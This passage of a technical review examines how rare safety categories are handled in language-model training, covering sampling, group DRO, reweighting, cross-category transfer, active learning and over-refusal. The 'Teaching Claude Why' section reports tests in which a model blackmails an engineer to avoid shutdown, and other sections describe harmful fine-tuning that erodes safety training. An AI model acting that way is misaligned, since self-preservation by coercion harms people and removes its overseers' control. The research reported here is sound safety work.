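At 150 examples, equal sampling beat random choice by 0.16 points, and the reported confidence intervals suggest a true difference between about 0.03 and 0.29. This was the largest gap at any size, though, and picking the largest of several comparisons exaggerates the effect. At 250 examples, the difference could easily be due to chance, and at 500 there was no difference.

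The number of examples mattered far more than their balance. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.53. At that rate, equal sampling at 150 examples had about the same effect as adding 30 random ones. A developer who can write 30 more examples may find that easier than balancing the sample.

Coverage may explain part of the pattern. If a category makes up 1% of the pool, a random sample of 150 has a 22% chance of missing it, compared with less than 1% for a sample of 500. If coverage were the only reason, equal sampling would help most at 50 examples, where a random sample would miss the category about 60% of the time, but it hardly helped there. With 14 categories, as in the taxonomy that Pham and colleagues drew on, 50 examples allow only three or four per category, which may be too few for the balance to matter.

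Choosing only refusals lowered the score further at most sizes, and at 100 examples it accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The results table doesn't include a random sample of refusals, so it can't show how much equal sampling adds when every example is a refusal. A filter for refusals may also discard the best examples in some categories, such as self-harm, where the right response may be a supportive reply.

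The benefit extended to Llama 3 and a Qwen model. With 100 examples, the version with equal numbers of refusals scored 1.57 on Llama 3, compared with 1.80 for random choice, and 0.97 on the Qwen model, compared with 1.09. On Mistral's model the two scored almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.72. The abstract reports a reduction in harm of up to 41% from only 0.05% more training data, but the 0.05% must be a slip, since even 50 examples are 0.25% of 20,000.

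Pham and colleagues found that as the number of safety examples grew, models refused noticeably more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the reductions in harm got smaller. These over-refusal results appear in an appendix, as graphs without exact numbers. The tests covered only methods that select refusals, so we can't tell from them whether balancing the categories affects over-refusal.

This experiment is closest to discarding common data, because it used a balanced subset of a larger pool and gave each example its normal weight. It doesn't test giving 50 rare examples a large weight or repeating them ten times per epoch. It also doesn't show whether equal sampling makes models safer in rare categories. The 700 test prompts cover 14 kinds of harm, an average of 50 each, but Pham and colleagues report only the overall score. Equal sampling could have lowered that score through large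 gains in rare categories or moderate gains in all categories.

### Group DRO against forgetting

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) used group DRO to make safety training last when companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. If some of that data is harmful, the model may lose much of its safety training, and even harmless data can weaken that training somewhat.

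They first identified which safety examples a model forgets. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful data and repeatedly tested it on the original safety examples. They put an example in the "vulnerable" group if the model first responded to it safely but gave a harmful response in any later test, and in the "invulnerable" group otherwise. Mostly the same examples were vulnerable across different fine-tuning tasks and amounts of harmful data.

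A new model then went through safety training with group DRO on the two groups. Standard group DRO would look only at the current loss, but the vulnerable examples have a different weakness. The model learns them successfully and then loses them when later training changes its parameters. Chen and colleagues therefore added a weight perturbation, a small change to the parameters chosen to do as much damage as possible. ("Weight" here means the model's parameters, not the importance of an example.) For group $g$, the change is

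$$\epsilon_g = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla L_g(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L_g(\theta) \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets its size. This step follows the gradient instead of going against it, so it makes the group's loss worse. The objective combines the loss before and after the change:

$$f_g(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\, L_g(\theta) + \lambda\, L_g(\theta + \epsilon_g)$$

During training, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns the right responses and then learns to keep them when its parameters change. The algorithm otherwise follows the group DRO update described earlier, with $f_g$ in place of the loss, but it uses the group weights as sampling probabilities. It samples a group with a high $f_g$ more often instead of multiplying its gradient. Before updating a group's probability, the algorithm divides $f_g$ by that probability to compensate for how rarely it samples the group.

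Suppose both groups have a loss of 0.2, but the damaging change raises it to 0.9 for the vulnerable group and 0.3 for the other. Standard group DRO would treat the groups equally. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their combined losses are 0.55 and 0.25, so the vulnerable group gets more weight. This might also help with memorized examples, whose ordinary loss is too close to zero for group DRO to give them much weight, though Chen and colleagues don't test that.

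A 7-billion-parameter Llama model received safety training on 2,000 examples and was then fine-tuned on one of four tasks with 10% harmful data mixed in. An average of 24.8% of its responses to harmful instructions were harmful across the four tasks, compared with 34.5% after standard safety training. The best of three other defences lowered the rate to 31.3%. The improvement over standard safety training was about 12 to 13 percentage points on two simple classification tasks, 10.6 on school mathematics and 3.4 on general instructions. Performance on the four tasks hardly changed.

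The method also reduced harmful responses when the later fine-tuning data was entirely harmless. After fine-tuning on a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, the rate of harmful responses was 12.4%, compared with 23.1% for standard training. On a Qwen model, which reused the groups from the Llama model, the rate was 22.1% with the method and 33.1% with standard training after five epochs of fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful.

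Several further tests on the film reviews varied the grouping and sampling:

| Version of the safety training | Harmful responses after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.9 |
| Invulnerable group only | 34.0 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3 |
| Inverse-frequency sampling | 28.6 |
| No groups | 26.4 |
| Full method, with 10% of examples in the wrong group | 21.1 |
| Full method | 20.0 |

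The 8.6-point gap between adaptive and inverse-frequency sampling is the best evidence so far that group DRO can beat fixed balancing in safety training. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a difference like this is about 2 points, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs might explain part of it, and the table includes no repeat runs. The version without groups did 2.2 points better than inverse-frequency sampling, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

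It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from group DRO. If the version without groups kept the weight perturbation, as the description suggests, about half of the improvement over standard training came without using groups. Chen and colleagues expect the sampler, ideally, to eventually choose both groups equally often, which inverse-frequency sampling usually does from the start. The advantage may therefore come from how the sampling probabilities change during training, or the probabilities may never have settled at equal values.

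The two groups are also not harm categories, and the vulnerable group could contain examples from every category. That group was smaller, and Chen and colleagues observe that such examples are often underrepresented in the data, so rarity may partly explain why the model forgets them. A developer could apply the same algorithm to 20 harm categories, such as self-harm and privacy, but the sampler would then have to estimate 20 losses instead of two, some of them from very few examples. The main results are averages over all harmful instructions, so the model could have become less safe on self-harm while improving on fraud.

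The paper doesn't measure over-refusal either. A model that refused every request would get a perfect harmfulness score. Such a model would fail the fine-tuning tasks, and this one did well on them, but those tasks used film reviews and maths problems, which rarely resemble harmful requests. This model also scored 40.1 on general instructions, compared with 39.7 after standard training, which is some evidence that it doesn't refuse everything. But that test had only 122 prompts and wasn't designed to include borderline-safe ones.

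A later experiment found a smaller benefit from reweighting. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) weights each fine-tuning example by how well it fits a trusted set of safe data. The weights alone lowered the harmfulness score from 0.426 to 0.377, whereas removing the most harmful examples lowered it to 0.205. This agrees with the earlier finding that discarding data can have a stronger effect than reweighting it. But the method weights examples individually, regardless of category, and the scores are averages, so they don't show whether the model became safer in rare categories.

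### Results by category in a safety classifier

Other work from 2026 addresses related kinds of imbalance. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) balances the preferred and rejected answers within each pair, not the categories that the pairs come from. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) limits harm on the worst prompts during fine-tuning and, for Qwen models, reports the 90th percentile of harm across prompts. A category with 0.5% of the prompts could fail completely and barely change that figure.

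Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) came closest to the missing study in *Baszta*. They trained a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters on 26,248 texts, each of which could have several labels. They compared training with and without weights for each category and kept everything else the same. Their loss was a version of the usual classification loss that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right.

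The experiment weighted each category by 1 minus its share of the texts, which favors rare categories much less than inverse-frequency weighting does. With about 1,250 self-harm examples and 4,500 sexual-content examples, inverse-frequency weighting would give a self-harm example 3.6 times the weight of a sexual-content example. The weights used were 0.94 and 0.82, a ratio of only 1.15. In the usual form of this loss, texts without a given label get the remaining weight, which would be 0.06 for self-harm and 0.18 for sexual content. If the experiment used that form, it mainly changed the balance between texts that have a given label and texts that don't.

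The table shows F1 on 520 adversarial prompts. It leaves out vulgar language, which had only four examples in the test.

| Category | Weight | Test prompts with this label | F1 without weights | F1 with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.94 | 31 | 0.820 | 0.824 |
| Hate | 0.88 | 43 | 0.575 | 0.439 |
| Crime | 0.84 | 505 | 0.965 | 0.984 |
| Sexual content | 0.82 | 18 | 0.606 | 0.462 |

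Results for self-harm, the rarest category in training, barely changed, while results for hate and sexual content became much worse. Górski and colleagues write that the weights helped crime and self-harm, which they describe as the two categories with the largest weights. In their figures, however, hate had a larger weight than crime and still lost 14 points.

The comparison is also uneven, because the F1 scores with and without weights seem to use thresholds chosen in different ways. A classifier gives each prompt a probability, and the prompt counts as a violation if that probability is above the threshold. For the scores without weights, the thresholds were chosen on the test prompts themselves, which inflates most of the scores. For the scores with weights, they seem to have been chosen on separate prompts. When Górski and colleagues chose thresholds on separate prompts for the unweighted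 model, with a slightly different split of the prompts, it scored 0.490 on hate and 0.983 on crime. Compared with those scores, the loss on hate would be about 5 points, and the gain on crime would disappear. The crime score means little, because a classifier that labelled every prompt as crime would score 0.985.

The average over the five categories fell from 0.699 to 0.656, but the lower score is still within the 95% interval around the unweighted score, 0.493 to 0.797. On held-out texts like those in the training data, the average rose slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914. In two further tests on hate, the weights raised F1 from 0.671 to 0.687 on cyberbullying texts and lowered it from 0.644 to 0.613 on short test cases for hate speech.

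## Can a rare rule learn from common ones, or does it need new examples?

Upsampling, loss reweighting and group DRO work with the examples a developer already has. If a model can apply what it learned from common harms to a rare one, the rare examples may need little extra emphasis. If the rare rule has its own boundary or required response, extra emphasis helps only to the extent that the existing examples show that boundary or response. The evidence so far suggests that much of what a model learns about harm applies across categories, but that the details of a particular rule often need their own examples.

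A single category can include some behavior that a model learns from common categories and some that needs new examples. A request for encouragement to self-harm resembles other requests for harmful content, so a model trained on violence or fraud examples may already have learned not to provide such encouragement. But those examples wouldn't teach the model to mention a crisis line or to give a worried parent a full answer. Copyright also calls for its own kind of limited answer, such as summarizing a song without reproducing its lyrics.

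A simple statistical model shows how much a category should rely on its own examples. Suppose that each category has an ideal threshold for refusing, that these thresholds vary between categories with variance $\tau^2$, and that each training example gives a noisy measurement of its category's threshold, with variance $\sigma^2$. If everything is normally distributed and the average threshold is well known, the best estimate for a category with $n$ examples is

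$$\lambda \times (\text{its own average}) + (1-\lambda) \times (\text{the average over all categories}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

With 50 self-harm examples and $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\lambda$ depends on how much the thresholds differ between categories. If they barely differ ($\tau^2 = 0.0025$), $\lambda$ is 0.11, so the developer should rely mostly on the other categories, and a large weight on the 50 examples would mainly add noise. If they differ a lot ($\tau^2 = 0.25$), $\lambda$ is 0.93, and the category's own examples should count for nearly everything. Training a language model involves a similar trade-off, although the model doesn't estimate thresholds one by one.

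### What do different harms share inside a model?

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a very small set of parameters that a model needs for writing harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks. Disabling the parameters identified from one kind of harm, such as malware, also greatly reduced harmful answers about others, such as hate speech. The researchers excluded prompts that belonged to both of the categories they were comparing, so overlapping requests don't explain the result.

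Sharing between categories can also spread mistakes. The altered models more often refused harmless questions about financial advice, which is close to topics that models learn to refuse. Training on related categories could likewise make a model refuse harmless requests in a rare category.

This is only indirect evidence about rare rules, because the altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. Recognizing a harmful request therefore seems to depend on mechanisms partly separate from those that produce harmful text, and a model must also recognize such requests to follow a safety rule.

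Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how three models recognize harm in 11 categories in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. For each category, they measured how a model's internal activity differed between harmful requests and similar harmless ones, then removed the part common to all categories. If models had only one shared sense of harm, the remainder would reflect only the topic. To test this, the researchers added the remainder to a model's activity while it processed harmless requests and asked it whether each request could cause harm.

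The remainder made all three models much more likely to call a harmless request harmful in two categories, hate and harassment, and adult content. The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm (which includes self-harm), illegal activity and privacy. It was weak or absent for the other five categories, including malware and fraud. The ranking of categories was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

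Models didn't always refuse requests they judged harmful. In the Qwen model, the remainder for hate raised the rate of harmful judgements by 61 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1% of the harmless requests. For illegal activity, the figures were 5 points and 7%. A model could therefore learn from common categories that a rare kind of request is harmful and still not respond to it correctly.

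These results suggest that training on other categories could help more with a rare rule about fraud than with a rare rule about hate. But the three models were similar in size, and the results may depend on how the 11 categories were defined. Both papers also examine finished models, so neither measures how much performance on a category with 50 examples improves when a developer trains on the others.

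### Categories with no examples of their own

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Dialectics of Alignment*. Their system, SafeMoE, starts with Mistral-7B, which gave safe answers to only 17% of their harmful test prompts. They add small sets of parameters called experts and train each one on harmful answers from a single category. A router then chooses two experts at each layer for every token and combines their outputs. The researchers train only the router on safe, informative answers, so that it learns to use the experts' knowledge of a topic without giving harmful details. The harmful knowledge remains in the experts' parameters, and someone with access to them could recover it by bypassing the router.

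The smallest version has four experts, one each for drugs and weapons, psychological harm, cybercrime, and economic crime. Its safe examples come from the same four categories. The paper reports results for 19 categories, so the other 15 had no expert and no safe examples. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, averaged over each set of categories.

| Safe examples in each of the four categories | Those four categories | The other 15 categories |
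|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| 20 | 74.7 | 83.4 |
| 50 | 78.7 | 85.5 |
| 100 | 81.9 | 86.2 |
| 200 | 83.5 | 87.3 |

Training on 80 examples in total raised the 15 untrained categories to 83%, higher than the four trained ones. The trained categories may be harder. With 20 examples each, drugs and weapons reached only 56%. Going from 20 to 200 examples raised the trained categories by 8.8 points and the untrained ones by 3.9, although the trained ones had more room to improve.

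Some untrained categories closely resemble trained ones. For example, white-collar crime resembles economic crime, and mental manipulation resembles psychological harm. But animal abuse and copyright don't closely resemble any of the four trained categories, and they reached 92% and 96% with 200 examples per trained category. Human trafficking gained less at first, scoring 66% with 20 examples and 82% with 200. Most scores in the runs with fewer examples are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 test prompts per category, so differences of a few points between categories mean little.

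A version with 18 experts and the same 800 safe examples further raised scores on the 15 categories from 87.3% to 91.0%, and on the original four from 83.5% to 90.4%. Since those four already had experts, the new experts must have helped outside their own categories.

The safety score is limited because GPT-4o judged only whether each response contained harmful content, so a polite refusal counted as safe in any category. The test can show that a model learned to avoid harmful answers about a topic it had no training examples for, but not that it learned a particular required response, such as a crisis referral. Even useless text could score well. When the researchers replaced the four experts with random ones, 80.5% of responses in the trained categories were judged safe, but they scored only 1.1 out of 10 for informativeness, compared with 7.5 for the ordinary four-expert version.

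The transfer also depended on the training method. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B directly on the 800 safe examples left the four trained categories at 16.0% and the other 15 at 20.0%. With 8,000 examples, the trained categories reached 74%. The comparison at 800 examples probably makes ordinary fine-tuning look worse than it is, because fine-tuning on so few examples damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues had much more success with 1,000 examples, though they started with a model that was already safe more than half the time.

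### A clause the classifiers never learned

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a clause they added to a safety policy. Under this clause, an assistant breaks the rules if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if its response contains nothing harmful. A reply that says only "Of course, I'd be happy to help with that" could therefore be a violation, so recognizing harmful content isn't enough to enforce the clause.

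Two safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver, had learned only categories of harmful content. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, each one's detection rate was about 12 percentage points lower for violations of the new clause than for violations of the clauses it was trained on. WildGuard, a third classifier whose training data covered this kind of agreement, caught 91% of the violations.

Sandoval and Topcu reduced the gap without retraining the classifiers. They used probes, small linear models that use a classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely its verdict is to match the deployer's policy. If the estimate is below one half, the system reverses the verdict. To train the probes, they had a language model label examples according to the policy, including the new clause. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both classifiers with probes caught violations of the new clause at a rate within 1.8 points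 of their rate for the trained clauses. On a second dataset, both classifiers improved on the new clause, but a gap remained.

Most of this improvement came from correcting missed violations across all clauses. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of violations of its trained clauses and 58% of violations of the new one. If probes recover 80% of the misses in each case, the rates become 94% and 91.6%, and the gap falls from 12 points to 2.4. Beaver's results roughly fit this pattern, as the probes recovered about the same share of misses for the new clause as for the old ones. With Llama-Guard-3, they recovered 7 points more for the new clause on PKU-SafeRLHF, but not on the second dataset.

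A linear probe can only use information that the classifier already represents. The classifiers must therefore have represented much of what the new clause required, and the probes learned how to use it from the labelled examples. A developer adding a clause might need new labels but not have to retrain a large model. However, the correction also raised the share of safe items wrongly flagged on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 4.9% to 8.0% for Llama-Guard-3 and from 1.8% to 8.8% for Beaver. The experiment covers only one added clause, and the gap could be much larger for a rule that depends on facts the classifier doesn't represent.

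### Do the examples need to explain the rule?

Some new examples can teach a model much more than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a kind of situation missing from its safety training. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three scenarios. The researchers attributed this largely to gaps in its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations where the model had no tools.

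The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
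| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the right decision in situations much like the test, but training on about 10,000 of them removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Examples where the model also discussed its values and the ethics of the choice worked far better. The advice examples were the most efficient, even though the user rather than the model faced the dilemma. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of automated alignment tests than models trained on either amount of test-like data.

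The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. In the last step of writing the advice examples, Claude revised each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. More variety also helped. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers left the users' requests unchanged but added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. This gave a small but significant improvement on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

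For the developer with 50 self-harm examples, these results suggest writing responses that explain why support is better than a flat refusal. Examples outside the category might also help if they teach the same principle, such as how to respond to someone in distress. But the experiments concern an AI agent's own misconduct, not its replies about a rare type of harm. Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training makes sense for some narrow problems, such as vulnerability to a specific jailbreak. A rule that requires one particular referral may be similarly narrow.

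### Why new examples add what weights can't

A category's contribution to a training step is its weight times the average gradient of its examples:

$$w_k \cdot \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} \nabla \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Raising $w_k$ makes this contribution larger but doesn't change its direction, which depends only on the examples. Adding a new example can change it. A new example also raises the category's effective sample size, which a weight shared by all the category's examples can't do, and it doesn't increase the risk of memorization the way repeating an existing example would.

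New examples are especially useful for covering unusual cases. Suppose 2% of self-harm requests come from people asking on behalf of a friend. The chance that 50 random examples include no such request is 0.98^50, or 36%. With 200 examples, it falls to 2%. Giving the original 50 examples ten times the weight leaves the chance at 36%.

New examples, such as borderline-safe prompts, can also show where a rule stops applying. If all 50 existing examples call for a crisis referral, weighting them more heavily could teach the model to give one whenever someone mentions self-harm, even in a question about a novel.

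### Finding rare examples in real use

Rare examples are expensive to find. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI handled this problem when it built a text moderation classifier in 2022. In a random sample of text from OpenAI's users, only 0.09% contained self-harm content and 0.03% contained hateful threats, so nearly everything people labelled from such a sample would have been harmless.

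OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The system scored a large random sample of user text, then selected some texts at random, some that scored as likely violations, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled these texts, and OpenAI added them to the training data for the next version of the classifier.

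In one experiment, active learning found examples of each of eight categories 10 to 22 times as often as random sampling did. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the texts it selected, compared with 0.03% of the random sample, and self-harm made up 1.85%, compared with 0.09%. At these rates, a developer who wanted 50 self-harm examples would have to label about 56,000 random texts, but only about 2,700 texts chosen by active learning.

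Both methods started with 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 labelled texts in each of three rounds. Active learning improved the resulting classifier more in every category. Unlike upsampling, it brought in new wording and situations from actual use.

Active learning can miss the same violations the classifier misses. If the classifier confidently scores posts about eating disorders as safe, they won't appear among the likely violations or the uncertain cases. They can turn up only in the random part of the sample, and random sampling finds rare cases slowly, which is why active learning was needed. If users have not yet triggered a rule, there are no real examples to find.

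### Writing and choosing examples

Developers can also have a language model write the examples. Markov and colleagues did this for self-harm because they had difficulty obtaining a public dataset to start from. They gave GPT-3 a template that varied details such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level, and labelled the results. For some rare categories, they later showed the model real examples and asked for more. They report that this noticeably improved performance.

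The researchers also generated twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data, and labelled it automatically according to what they had asked the model to write. Adding this text made the classifier worse. They suspect that its errors outweighed its benefits because they already had a large, carefully labelled dataset. A developer with almost no examples might still gain from noisy ones.

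Examples from real use improved self-harm detection much more than synthetic ones did. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more violations with fewer false alarms. With 90,000 public examples, the score was 0.063. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from real use raised it to 0.621.

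This comparison is somewhat unfair to synthetic data. The synthetic examples were meant to fix known weaknesses, particularly in hate speech, where they raised the score from 0.417 to 0.551. The test texts also came from real use, which favoured training data from the same source.

More recently, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, try to choose a small set of examples that covers many kinds of harm. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which have a recognizable meaning, such as biological weapons or the legal implications of copying media. They count a feature as safety-related if it is active more often in safety prompts than in ordinary instructions. They then choose prompts one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most new safety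 features per word.

This procedure favours rare topics without needing category labels. Once the selected prompts include a feature, further examples of it add nothing, so a feature found in five prompts counts as much as one found in 5,000. Dividing by the number of words keeps long prompts, which activate more features, from dominating the selection. According to separate labels from a language model, 1,200 prompts chosen this way covered 91.7% of safety features, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 chosen at random.

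Li and colleagues tested the method by training a Llama model on 1,200 examples chosen in five ways from the same pool. The table shows the rate of unsafe responses, averaged over six sets of test prompts.

| How the examples were chosen | Unsafe responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Fewest safety features | 13.2 |
| At random | 13.1 |
| Grouping by similarity of meaning | 12.2 |
| Most new safety features | 10.9 |
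| Most new safety features per word | 8.9 |

Choosing examples for new features per word had the lowest rate on five of the six sets. Most of its advantage over random choice came from jailbreak prompts, with smaller gains on plainly worded harmful requests. Deliberately choosing examples with few safety features did almost as well on average as choosing at random. This is odd, because low coverage should have done worse if coverage were the whole explanation.

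The final dataset has 2,400 examples, half of them borderline-safe prompts meant mainly to reduce over-refusal. Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote each of these prompts until a safety classifier flagged it, and also checked that the prompt was still harmless. A professional annotator judged 91% of a sample of 200 suitable.

Li and colleagues report results by test set, so they don't show whether rare categories improved more than common ones. Their method also needs a pool that already contains the right examples. If a new clause requires a response that appears nowhere in the pool, someone has to write it.

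## How much over-refusal do these methods cause?

Giving a rare safety category extra weight can cause a lot of over-refusal if every example in it is a refusal. The effect should be much smaller if the category also includes similar requests that the model should answer. None of the experiments below reweights a single rare category and then counts the harmless requests the model refuses, so the best available estimates come from simple calculations and from experiments that changed the total amount of refusal data.

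### Why extra weight raises the odds of refusal

Suppose a model can't tell certain prompts apart, such as messages that mention an overdose. In its training data, 1% of the responses to these prompts are refusals and 99% are ordinary helpful answers. Average-loss training then favours a refusal probability of 1%, which matches the data. Now suppose the refusals all belong to a rare category with a weight of $w$. If refusals make up a share $p$ of the examples and the model refuses with probability $q$, the weighted loss is

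$$-w\,p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each fraction is the odds of refusal, the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing. A weight of 10 therefore multiplies the odds by 10. Odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, so the probability rises from 1% to about 9%. Showing each refusal ten times as often has the same effect.

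| Refusal probability without extra weight | With a weight of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 34.5% |
| 20% | 71.4% |

The odds usually rise by less than this. If half of the refusals come from other categories with no extra weight, the 1% becomes 5.3% instead of 9.2%. The calculation also assumes that the model can't separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Where it can, extra weight shouldn't make it refuse the harmless ones more often.

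The effect on users depends on how the model generates responses. If it samples from its probabilities, it would refuse 9% of the time. If it always gives the most probable response, it would switch to refusing only prompts whose refusal probability was already above 1 in 11.

Group DRO can produce a much larger shift, because its weights have no fixed limit. In the earlier case where 50 self-harm examples reach half the total weight, each one counts 199 times as much as a common example. That would raise a 1% refusal probability to 67%.

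The shift disappears if the category contains harmless prompts in the right proportion. If the 99 helpful answers belonged to the same category as the one refusal, they would all get the same weight and the probability of refusal would stay at 1%. The same shift can produce confident false alarms in a toxicity classifier, but a developer can compensate by raising the threshold for flagging a text, which isn't possible in a chatbot because it has no single threshold.

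### How refusals spread to similar prompts

A model may also refuse harmless prompts because they share wording with harmful ones in its training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help making a video in which actors pose as satisfied customers. Training a model to refuse this request teaches it to avoid the deception, but it can also link refusals to harmless parts of the request, such as "create a video" or "can you help me", which the researchers call refusal triggers.

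The test used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts, removing the harm and keeping everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. The test also included three sets of paraphrases, each less similar to the original than the last.

They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which initially refused only 4% of the rewritten prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. In another version, they added general instructions and weighted the refusal loss at 0.2 and the general loss at 0.8. That model refused 71%. On the loosest paraphrases, the first trained model refused 96% and the second 45%. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying a weight, but the first version had no general data, so the comparison provides little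 evidence about more moderate changes.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread through gradients. When a model trains on refusing a harmful prompt $x$, its parameters move in the direction that makes this refusal more probable. The same move also changes the probability of refusing another prompt $x'$. In simplified form, for a learning rate $\eta$ and a weight $w$, the change is

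$$\Delta \log p(\text{refuse} \mid x') \approx \eta\, w\, \nabla \log p(\text{refuse} \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log p(\text{refuse} \mid x)$$

The dot product is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Lu and colleagues use a more detailed version for the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses. They compared 25 harmful, 25 borderline-safe and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the harmful and borderline-safe prompts started high and hardly changed during safety training. Even a question about how hurricanes form briefly had a refusal probability of about 10%.

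The weight $w$ multiplies the intended change on harmful prompts and the unwanted change on harmless ones by the same factor. A larger weight therefore speeds up both changes without helping the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Training a model to refuse one category of request can make it refuse harmless requests on other topics. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion. The refusal rate rose from 9% to 85% for such requests, but it also rose from 2% to 74% on the harmless prompts in XSTest. On three broader tests of harmful requests, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 26% to 0.1%, so the training would look like a great success if judged by those tests alone. This over-refusal is probably close to the worst case, because the training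 set contained only refusals.

### How much does the share of refusals matter?

General instruction data can limit over-refusal. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) ran the most controlled test of this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, using a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They kept the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests in every training set and varied only the amount of general instruction data, from 10% to 60% of the mix in ten-point steps. The table shows five of the six runs.

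| General data in the mix | General examples (approximate) | Harmful prompts refused, out of 16 | Harmless prompts refused, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 16 (100%) | 11 (32.4%) |
| 30% | 780 | 16 (100%) | 5 (14.7%) |
| 40% | 1,210 | 15 (93.8%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| 50% | 1,820 | 14 (87.5%) | 2 (5.9%) |
| 60% | 2,730 | 15 (93.8%) | 4 (11.8%) |

Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as general data rose from 10% to 50% of the mix, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. The fall is probably real, since a drop from 11 refusals to 2 out of 34 prompts is unlikely to be chance. The later rise is only two more refusals, which could easily be chance. The researchers trained only one model on each mix, so some of the differences could also come from variation between runs. They recommend 40% as a compromise but describe the result as exploratory.

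The fall in over-refusal roughly matches the odds calculation. The mix has 3.2 refusals for every helpful response at 10% general data and 0.73 at 50%, so the odds of refusal in the mix fall by a factor of about 4. The measured odds of over-refusal fell by a factor of about 8, but with so few test prompts, the true factor could well be 4.

The researchers had already run into the same problem by accident while developing the model. They greatly increased the number of refusals but kept only 200 general examples, which cut the general share from about 49% to 11%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Restoring the general share brought over-refusal down to 23.5%, but the model still refused some requests it should have answered, such as how to help a friend in crisis. They then nearly doubled the number of helpful examples, partly by upsampling (repeating) those about crises, and over-refusal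 fell to 11.8%. On a larger test, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on school mathematics. Their graphs show that better safety generally came with more over-refusal on XSTest, as in the earlier experiments on behaviour-aware sampling. But more safety data didn't always improve safety. A larger share of BeaverTails examples made the models less safe, which the researchers attribute to noisy data. A small share of examples from Aegis, another safety dataset, was very effective, but adding more sometimes increased harmful responses again.

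DataRx selects safety examples where the model's own response is furthest from a refusal. Across seven fine-tuning tasks, with one BeaverTails example for every 100 task examples, it lowered the Llama model's average rate of harmful responses to 13.7%, compared with 20.2% without any safety data and 59.2% with randomly chosen examples. Much of the gap between DataRx and random selection may come from avoiding bad examples, because DataRx chooses only from refusals of harmful requests, while the random sample can include unsafe answers.

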